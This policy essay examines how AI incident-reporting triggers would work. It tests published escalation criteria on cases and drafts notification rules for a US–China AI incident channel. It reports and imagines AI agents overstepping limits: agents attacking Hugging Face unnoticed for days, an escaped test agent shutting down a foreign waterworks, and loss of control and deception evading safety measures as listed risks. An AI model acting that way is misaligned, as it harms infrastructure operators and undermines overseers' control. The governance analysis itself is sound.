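| 10. Russian poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Severity |

The data poisoning was part of the influence campaign, so the ten incidents amount to nine separate cases. Three did not get past the first two criteria. One was the Israeli targeting systems, which reportedly operated with little human review, though the Israeli military disputes this. Gomez and colleagues thought it would have been the most severe case, and they suggest referring such cases to another body instead of dropping them. They also say that their framework excludes no domains, which is hard to reconcile with discarding this one.

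Criterion 3, the short list of events that should escalate immediately, did not decide any of the ten cases. The Hugging Face breach, which came three months after the full version of the study, would have been a better test of it. OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down at any time, but for days it did not know that they were attacking anyone. One assessor might say that the company never lost control, and another that its ability to intervene was hardly "confirmed" while it was unaware of the attack.

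### Espionage, deepfakes and ricin

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group linked to China was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. AI was clearly a cause, since it did most of the work, from finding weaknesses to taking data, and people stepped in only for key decisions. Criterion 3 did not apply because nobody had stolen model weights or sought help with a weapon, and Anthropic kept control of its model and disrupted the campaign. There was no earlier incident to group it with. Gomez and colleagues rated the harm at level 4 because the attackers had compromised infrastructure in several countries, and the case escalated at that point.

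That rating depended on Anthropic's own account, because outside researchers could not verify its main claims. A company in its position could have made the attack sound like level 3. The incident would probably still have been escalated, because criterion 6 requires only confirmed harm in two countries. A simple rule placed after a standard can therefore limit withholding, as long as the company reveals where the victims are.

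The deepfakes escalated under that rule. In January 2026, thousands of users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Nearly a tenth of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, so the assessors grouped the images under criterion 4. In the case-by-case results, even the group reached only level 3, though it did so in several categories. The scale does not add harms across categories, has no good measure of distress or lost dignity, and makes no adjustment for child victims.

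The case escalated because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which proved that the harm had crossed borders, but by then those regulators did not need a warning. A trigger that requires confirmed harm in two countries is easy to apply, but it may not be met until the other governments already know about the incident.

In November 2025 Indian authorities announced that they had disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison found in castor beans. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that an AI had helped. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case under criterion 1. If an AI's help had been confirmed, the case would have escalated immediately under criterion 3.

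Criterion 1 keeps a case open while evidence about AI is incomplete, so discarding this one does not fit its wording. The authors raise the possibility of a "hold for investigation" result. Indian investigators and OpenAI would hold any chatbot records, so other states could not check whether an AI had been involved. A government that did not want to report such a plot could say for months that the link was unproven. Putting a vague condition in front of a precise list lets states withhold even the listed events.

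### Four causes of missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing laws that lead to missed incidents. A general test would help with some of them, but less than one might expect.

One problem is requiring proof of harm that the reporting company cannot see. A developer may learn that its model explained how to make a pathogen without knowing what the customer did next. The paper proposes dropping the harm condition when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can observe both the danger and its results. A general test could do this by covering harm that *may* occur, but so could a list without harm conditions, such as the one LawAI proposed for California.

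General tests that require predicting harm can fail too. Before the February 2026 school shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account for violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping how each kind of incident unfolds and who can observe each stage. A drafter could then attach the duty to report to the earliest stage that somebody can recognise.

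Laws also miss incidents that are serious only in aggregate, because each one is assessed separately. An official who sees a single fake image will reasonably call it minor, whether the trigger is a list or a general test. A million such images could count as "serious" together, but somebody has to group them first. A developer can reliably group incidents only by technical causes within its own systems. Spotting the same behaviour in several companies' models requires a central body with data from all of those companies.

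A general test has one advantage here because it needs no time limit. Investigators linked the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, when the time limits in criterion 4 had expired. But three of the four incidents in that group left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. A French government agency, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern, so a duty on developers would not have led to a report of it, however the duty was worded.

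The third cause is legal wording that nobody can test in practice, and a general test is more likely to create this problem than solve it. The EU's AI Act includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply this, an engineer would need to know every such obligation, what would infringe it, and how an infringement would appear in the company's data. California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophe are much easier to test, but they would exclude a breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend measurable thresholds between these extremes, and use the EU's rules for financial firms as an example.

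The remaining cause is that laws treat an incident as a distinct event. Some harm builds up without one, so neither a list of events nor a general test of an event's severity can cover it.

### Thresholds that a bank can measure

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers failures of, and attacks on, financial firms' computer systems. The detailed thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). A firm must generally report an incident as "major" if it affects a critical service and meets at least two thresholds from a list that includes:

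- more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for critical services;
- an impact in two or more EU countries;
- costs above €100,000.

Suppose a bank's payment service is down for three hours and 12% of its clients cannot use it. That meets the thresholds for clients and downtime, so the bank must report it. If the service is back after one hour and only the client threshold is met, the bank does not have to report it. A regulator could check either result from the length of the outage and the number of clients affected.

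Small incidents also count as a major one if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and would qualify when taken together. Firms have to check for this every month. The criteria still require some judgement, for instance about which clients are important enough to count on their own.

The regulation is also stricter about intrusions than California's law. Under it, malicious, unauthorised access to a firm's critical systems should always count as major, because the consequences may not be known at first. A bank in Hugging Face's position would almost certainly have had to report the breach.

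AI developers could not simply adopt DORA's numerical thresholds, because a developer may not know how many people its model has harmed, whereas a bank knows how many of its clients lost access. DORA avoids this problem by requiring the firm that suffers the incident to report it. A similar duty on organisations that AI agents attack would give governments facts that the developer does not have. Financial firms also have frequent and fairly similar outages, so Kaplow would expect rules to work for them. DORA is weaker evidence about how to handle a rare event such as the ricin plot.

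### Reporting a change in the rate of harm

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe risk of "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither company could say how much of the harm its chatbot had caused, and no incident began on a particular day.

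Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". The people affected by any widely used chatbot will always be spread across two or more countries, so criterion 6 is permanently met. If that counts as a reason to escalate, governments will be alerted constantly. If it does not, they may fail to notice when the harm gets worse. Replacing criterion 6 with the word "serious" would not help, because half a million people in distress each week would always count as serious.

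One proposal is to report abnormal changes in the rate of harm. Banks and their regulators already treat card fraud this way. Some fraud is always going on, so they look for a rise above the expected level. For AI, companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously and agree on how large a change is worth reporting.

Suppose, for example, that the normal rate is 0.07% and a developer must report any week in which it exceeds 0.10%. If an update made the chatbot more flattering and the rate rose to 0.12%, the developer would have to report that week. The threshold would give the duty to report a definite start date, even though the harm has no clear beginning.

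The threshold has to allow for random variation. In a random sample of 100,000 users, a rate of 0.07% means about 70 cases, but in most weeks the count would fall between 54 and 86. A threshold of 0.08% would therefore produce a false alarm about one week in ten, while a threshold of 0.10% would almost never produce one.

A rate can also hide a growing problem. If the number of users doubles and the rate stays at 0.07%, twice as many people are affected and nobody has to report anything. Slow increases can go unreported too. If the rate rises by 10% a year and the parties reset the baseline every January, the rate will be 2.6 times as high after ten years without ever triggering a report. Keeping the original baseline would prevent this.

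Developers decide what to count, which is the harder problem. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment" only partly overlap, and a company could lower its reported rate by defining the harm more narrowly, which would be another form of withholding. The parties would have to agree on the definitions in advance, and someone outside the company would need enough access to check the counts.

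Most standing conditions don't suit an emergency warning, and regular published statistics would probably work better for them. A sudden jump can warrant a warning, because an update to a popular chatbot can reach users in every country on the same day.

### What a better test would measure

Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results themselves. Nobody independent decided which cases deserved an international response, so the five escalations may not all have been correct. Even if they were, the five escalations cover only four separate cases. Criteria that missed a third of serious incidents would still catch four in a row about one time in five.

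The study also did not measure whether independent assessors would agree, and inconsistencies in its own accounts suggest that they might not. In one summary, the espionage case triggers immediate escalation, but in the detailed walkthrough it passes criterion 3 and escalates on severity. The combined harm from the deepfakes is level 3 in the walkthrough but level 4 or 5 elsewhere. The psychological harm case is level 4 in the walkthrough but below level 4 in every category in the discussion.

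Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on what people are judging. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort AI service failures into four categories by cause. When they relabelled 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people independently coded 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on whether to flag an incident as a worst case.

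Severity may be even harder to rate consistently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) reports a reliability score of 0.19 for three experts' ratings of potential harm, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes because they had different clinical approaches, so more careful reading would not necessarily have helped. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but this result gives little reason to expect governments to agree on which incidents are level 3 and which are level 4.

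A better test could start with the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The version that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes has 1,498 incidents, already rated for severity from 0 to 5. Researchers could then:

1. Draw a few hundred incidents at random, and add extra severe ones so that there are enough to measure misses.
2. Ask officials from several countries to judge each incident separately, using only what was known in the first day or two.
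3. Give some officials a list, some a general test and some a mixed trigger, chosen at random.
4. Have a separate panel, which knows how each incident turned out, decide whether other governments needed a warning.
5. Count the missed incidents, the false alarms and how often the officials agreed.

Edelstein and colleagues did part of this for the health regulations' test and concluded that more prescriptive criteria and better training could improve the results.

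False alarms matter particularly because most AI incidents are minor. Suppose that 30 of the 1,498 incidents deserved an international response and that the criteria wrongly escalated 10% of the others. Governments would receive about 147 false alarms and at most 30 useful warnings. The actual false alarm rate could be higher than 10%, because any confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate a case.

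Researchers would still learn little about withholding from this design, because the officials would be judging incidents that could not embarrass them. Researchers could ask half of the officials to act as the government responsible for the incident, with a trade deal or an election at stake. If that half reported fewer incidents than the other half under the general test, but not under the list, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much withholding the general test allows.

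## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. But neither government has said publicly which incidents should be reported through it, or promised to use it. Officials from the two countries would be good subjects for an experiment on withholding incident reports, because each government expects the other to use bad news against it.

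### How the wording changed

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately accept it. By the end of that week President Xi Jinping had made a state visit to Washington, and both governments had announced a channel. Their descriptions of what it is for differ:

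| When | Who | Incidents the channel is for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent's proposal | Those that could affect national security |
| 25 September | The White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | China's State Council | "AI incidents" |
| November | Bessent | Serious ones involving each country's own models |

The first description comes from SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, neither of which limits the channel to serious or major incidents. Bessent brought back the word "serious" in November, but China does not seem to have adopted it.

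"SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". Both sides probably mean the same thing, but if a fairly simple model jammed the cranes at a foreign port, an American official who didn't want to report it could argue that the model was not a superintelligence.

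The phrase "own models" is harder to interpret. Suppose a criminal in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it against an American bank. China might say that the model stopped being its own when the developer published the weights.

### A means of warning without a duty to warn

According to the published texts, the two countries "agreed to establish" a channel, but neither has so far undertaken to report anything on it. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, by contrast, obliges each side to notify the other immediately. If an American AI agent damaged a Chinese port and the US government said nothing, China could complain about the damage but not about a broken promise to warn it.

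A channel can be useful even without a duty to report. A government that fears retaliation for an accident wants to explain itself quickly, and it helps to know whom to call. But a government is much less likely to use the channel to share news it would rather keep to itself.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

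The two governments had also set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance this dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The presidents met for an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. But AsiaOne's *Trump,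 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope in one sentence as both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone strike on a single lorry would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second.

News reports of these interviews mention no threshold, operator or response time for the incident channel, and neither government appears to have published these details since. It is also unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the November round of the dialogue or officials held that round separately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

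The two sides held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which suggests that trade officials might run the channel. Trade officials meet often, which helps, but they would not be on call when an AI agent got into a power station. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the dialogue. The governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An attack by a runaway agent could plausibly be reported through either channel, so the governments should decide in advance which one to use.

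### Three triggers the channel could have

If the two governments did want a duty to notify, they could write it in any of these ways:

1. A short list. Each party shall notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent run from its territory has entered computers in the other's territory without permission, that someone has taken the weights of a registered model, or that a registered model has passed an agreed score on a test of help with biological weapons.
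2. A general test. Each party shall promptly notify the other of any AI incident under its jurisdiction that could seriously harm the other, or that the other could mistake for an attack.
3. A mixed trigger. Each party shall notify the other of any event on the short list, and of any other event that meets the general test.

The phrase about mistaking an incident for an attack responds to LaRoche's concern. It may also be easier to apply than "seriously harm", since officials can ask what they would think if the same thing happened in their own country.

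Two hypothetical cases show how the triggers differ. In one, an American company is testing agents that repair industrial software when one escapes and shuts down the pumps at a waterworks in a Chinese city. In the other, a Chinese laboratory finds that an unreleased model can break into a type of controller used in power stations in both countries.

| Trigger | Agent at the waterworks | Model that can attack power stations |
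|---|---|---|
| Short list | Notice due once the company learns that its agent got in | No notice due, because no entry covers hacking ability |
| General test | Notice due, if Washington accepts that the harm could be serious or that China could suspect an attack | Notice arguably due, but Beijing can say that nothing has happened yet |
| Mixed trigger | Notice due under the list | Same as the general test |

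The drafters could add a hacking test to the list. But both governments use hacking for espionage, so neither is likely to agree to tell the other how well its best model can hack.

### The agent at the waterworks

At first, nobody would know everything that had happened. The Chinese engineers would see that the pumps had stopped, and might find an intruder in their logs, but they wouldn't know whose it was. The American company might know only that one of its agents had behaved oddly. OpenAI, for example, took days to connect its own test with the attack on Hugging Face. The US government might learn later still, because no federal law clearly requires the company to report.

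A notice would reveal that an American agent did the damage, that the company failed to contain it, and roughly what the agent can do to Chinese industrial systems. But it would also give China an innocent explanation before anyone in Beijing settled on a worse one.

China could check much of the notice. If it lists the network addresses the agent used and the times it was active, the waterworks can compare them with its logs within minutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also quotes, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details, and network addresses would fit that description. A match would show where the agent came from but not that its escape was an accident. To check that, Chinese investigators would want the company's instructions to the agent and a record of what it did, which the company would be reluctant to hand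 over.

A false alarm would be fairly cheap. The waterworks might run its pumps by hand for a day while engineers searched for an agent that was never there. Suppose this costs $2 million, and that a correct early warning would save $50 million. Counting both countries' interests, the Americans should send a notice whenever the chance *p* that the agent really is in the waterworks satisfies

> *p* × $50 million > (1 − *p*) × $2 million

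which means that *p* is above about 4%.

Washington's own calculation could be very different. Suppose the embarrassment of sending any notice is as bad for Washington as losing $10 million. If it stays silent and the agent is there, China has a 20% chance of tracing the attack, and the resulting crisis would be as bad for Washington as losing $100 million. The expected loss from silence is then *p* × $20 million, so if Washington considers only its own interests, it sends a notice only if *p* is above 50%.

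Under the general test, a government could set its threshold anywhere between 4% and 50%, because "could" does not specify a probability. The short list does no better at this stage, since it requires notice only after the company has *learned* that its agent got in. Changing the entry to "has reason to suspect" would help but would also make the rule vaguer. Better tracing might help more. If China had an 80% chance of identifying the source, the same selfish government would send a notice whenever *p* was above 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but the two thresholds differ whenever the sender bears the embarrassment and the recipient bears most of the damage.

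### The discovery in the laboratory

In the other case, only the laboratory's staff and perhaps a few Chinese officials would know. The United States would learn from a notice that China has a model able to attack power stations, and would get some idea of how far Chinese research has got. If the notice described the flaw in the controller, American operators could fix it. But American intelligence agencies could also use the flaw against other countries, or against Chinese power stations that had not yet installed the repair. China would therefore want to fix its own controllers first, even if it intended to warn the Americans.

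The United States could easily check a notice by testing the described flaw on its own controller. It could not check whether the laboratory had found five more flaws and not reported them. If no notice arrived, it would have no reason to suspect that the laboratory had found any flaws.

A false alarm could do more harm here than at the waterworks. Suppose the model did well on the test only because the answers had leaked into its training data. By the time the Chinese laboratory discovers this, the United States may have ordered its own developers to build something similar. China could send a correction, but American officials might assume that China was trying to hide a success.

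A message between governments may be the wrong response to this event. The laboratory could instead tell the company that makes the controllers, which could send a repair to customers in both countries without explaining who had found the flaw or how. Neither government would learn much about the other's models, but the power stations would be safer. This only works for a flaw that somebody can fix. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, no manufacturer could send out a repair.

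The general clause in the mixed trigger would add a duty that the other side could hardly ever enforce in such cases. The clause could still help officials who want to send a warning, because they often have to persuade colleagues who don't, which is easier if they can point to an obligation. One could argue that an unenforceable duty is worse than none, because each government will assume that the other is ignoring it. Even so, helping these officials seems a good enough reason to include the clause, provided nobody relies on it to reveal secret capabilities.

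### Practice cases instead of court cases

Neither government is likely to let a court or the other side decide what "could seriously harm" means. But they could make their interpretations more predictable by working through example cases together before an incident occurs.

As a simple method, each side could write short descriptions of ten incidents. Officials in each country would separately mark all twenty "notify" or "do not notify", then compare answers. They would publish the cases they agreed on as an annex to the general test and discuss the others. If explaining their answers did not resolve a disagreement, they would need a more precise entry.

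Some of the agreement between the two sides could be due to chance. If each answered "notify" for a random 80% of the cases, they would give the same answer in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), or about fourteen out of twenty. If each did so for a random half, they would agree on only about ten. The set should therefore include plenty of incidents that are not worth reporting. National health offices also did worst on this kind of case when researchers tested them on invented outbreaks.

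Writing cases might reveal secrets, since a government that proposes a detailed scenario about a satellite network, for instance, may have a reason to be thinking about it. Starting with public incidents avoids this. For example, the officials could take OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal in June and imagine that the portal was Chinese. OpenAI reported no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. The short list would require notice of such a breach. Under the general test, one official might say that nobody suffered serious harm, and another that any government would suspect espionage if it found a foreign agent in its health systems. It would be useful for them to discover that disagreement before a real incident.

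Joint exercises would show when officials decide to send a notice and how long the other side takes to answer, which written cases can't. Officials could receive the facts of an invented incident a few at a time, as they would in a real one. The two governments might learn, for instance, that a company's report takes eleven hours to reach the person allowed to use the channel. Every practice message would need a clear label so that nobody mistook it for a real warning, as people did with the American training scenario in 1979.

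After each real notice, the two sides could compare what each knew at the time and whether the warning came early enough. Reviewing only these notices would miss incidents that should have been reported but weren't, so either government should also be able to request a review of an incident it learned about in another way, much as WHO can ask a state about an outbreak in the news. The reviewers would have to give reasons for their conclusions, which WHO's emergency committees often failed to do.

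Practice cases avoid two of the weaknesses that Kaplow sees in precedent. They provide guidance before an accident happens, and officials can cover twenty kinds of incident in a week, whereas a court would learn from only one. An annex of agreed cases would also make the general test somewhat more like a rule.

However, precedent is predictable partly because a judge will apply it even to people who want a different answer. Officials have nothing to lose by marking an imaginary incident "notify". When a real one happens, their government can say that the facts are different, and nobody can overrule it, although it would at least have to explain the difference. If the United States had agreed that a test agent stopping pumps in a foreign city was reportable, it could not easily claim later that the waterworks incident was too minor to mention. An annex of cases would therefore make dishonest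 readings harder to defend, and would probably do more to prevent honest disagreements. It would do very little about incidents that the other side never hears of.

### What to prepare before a crisis

Proposals for preparing the United States and China for an AI emergency differ on what to settle first. In a 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues call for draft agreements to be ready before a crisis, with "red lines" that define unacceptable risks. They think the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through treaties, and China cannot accept outside access to its model weights and training. They expect fast progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, and think governments will then do better with texts and institutions they already have.

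The September agreement came six months later without a crisis on the scale they describe, although the Hugging Face breach that July may have helped bring it about. The agreement is a weak counterexample because it commits neither side to anything that would limit its companies.

The nuclear convention supports their argument for preparation, since its drafters could reuse earlier guidelines. But the drafters also copied an undefined phrase from those guidelines, and it is still in the text forty years later. Likewise, a draft AI agreement that leaves "serious incident" undefined because nobody has time to argue about it now may well become the final text, since there will be no time during the crisis either.

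Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend that governments set conditions in advance for using crisis powers at home. The channel could use the same conditions. Each government would tell the other what activates its emergency procedures and send a notice whenever it activated them. Officials could apply this trigger without guessing how an incident would affect the other country. But a government that wanted to hide an incident could avoid declaring an emergency, and some incidents, like the agent at the waterworks, might cause no emergency in the country they came from.

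The Institute for Security and Technology puts regular contact first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". There is a good case for this even if officials have little to report, because people who exchange a routine message every week will notice when one doesn't arrive and will know whom to call at night. But the two sides could talk regularly and still not know which incidents matter, and the contact can end, as the New START notices did in 2023. Working through sample cases would give officials something to discuss at regular meetings, and would leave a written result even if the meetings stopped.

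A more direct approach is to agree on a definition. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes without endorsing its views, suggests that a critical incident could include:

- unauthorised removal of model weights;
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm;
- failure of biological safeguards;
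- deception that gets around safety measures;
- behaviour outside intended limits;
- a significant loss of control.

The list is less precise than it looks. The entry on weights is close to a rule, but "significant" loss of control is a general test. "Behaviour outside intended limits" could cover a chatbot that swears at a customer, so a government that took the entry literally would send notices constantly. The cyberattack entry applies too late, because it requires notice only once there is harm. At the waterworks, that means after the pumps have stopped, unless the entry on behaviour applies first. The list does not cover the discovery that a model can attack power stations. The article also names large-scale manipulation as one of four dangers that worry governments everywhere, yet none of the six entries clearly covers it.

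The article proposes a reporting window of about 72 hours, which it says would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. That roughly matches the health regulations, but the nuclear convention requires reporting "forthwith". A 72-hour window might be acceptable for stolen weights but would be far too slow for the waterworks, so a single deadline for all six entries makes little sense.

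The definition could build on existing rules. The article points out that California and New York have reporting laws and that Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Companies in both countries will therefore already be sorting incidents into categories, and the two governments could look for the ones that overlap. The article also suggests a common reference point for which models to cover, at 10^26 to 10^27 training operations combined with unusually advanced capabilities. Like California's threshold, that could leave out the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

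### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

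Unlike Washington and Beijing, the Paris signatories have promised to share alerts. But they left "serious" undefined, so each signatory can decide what the promise covers. Common risk limits would have helped define the word. If the signatories had agreed, for example, that no model should be able to enter a hospital's network without permission, any model that did so would have been a natural case for an alert.

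Companies signed the Call themselves, which gives it one advantage over a channel between governments. A developer will usually know about an incident before its government does, and a company that has promised to share alerts has less reason to wait for a foreign ministry to approve one. The companies can still be slow or selective, and the Call appears to contain no penalty for this.

Other countries also have a stake in what the United States and China report, because an agent that gets into a Chinese waterworks can get into a Kenyan one. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global governance, said the UN should remain the main channel. For now, a country's chance of being warned depends partly on what it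 has signed and with whom. If an OpenAI agent broke into a French hospital, both the company and the French government would be parties to a promise to share alerts. If the same agent broke into a Chinese hospital, a warning would depend on OpenAI telling the US government and on the US government choosing to use the channel.
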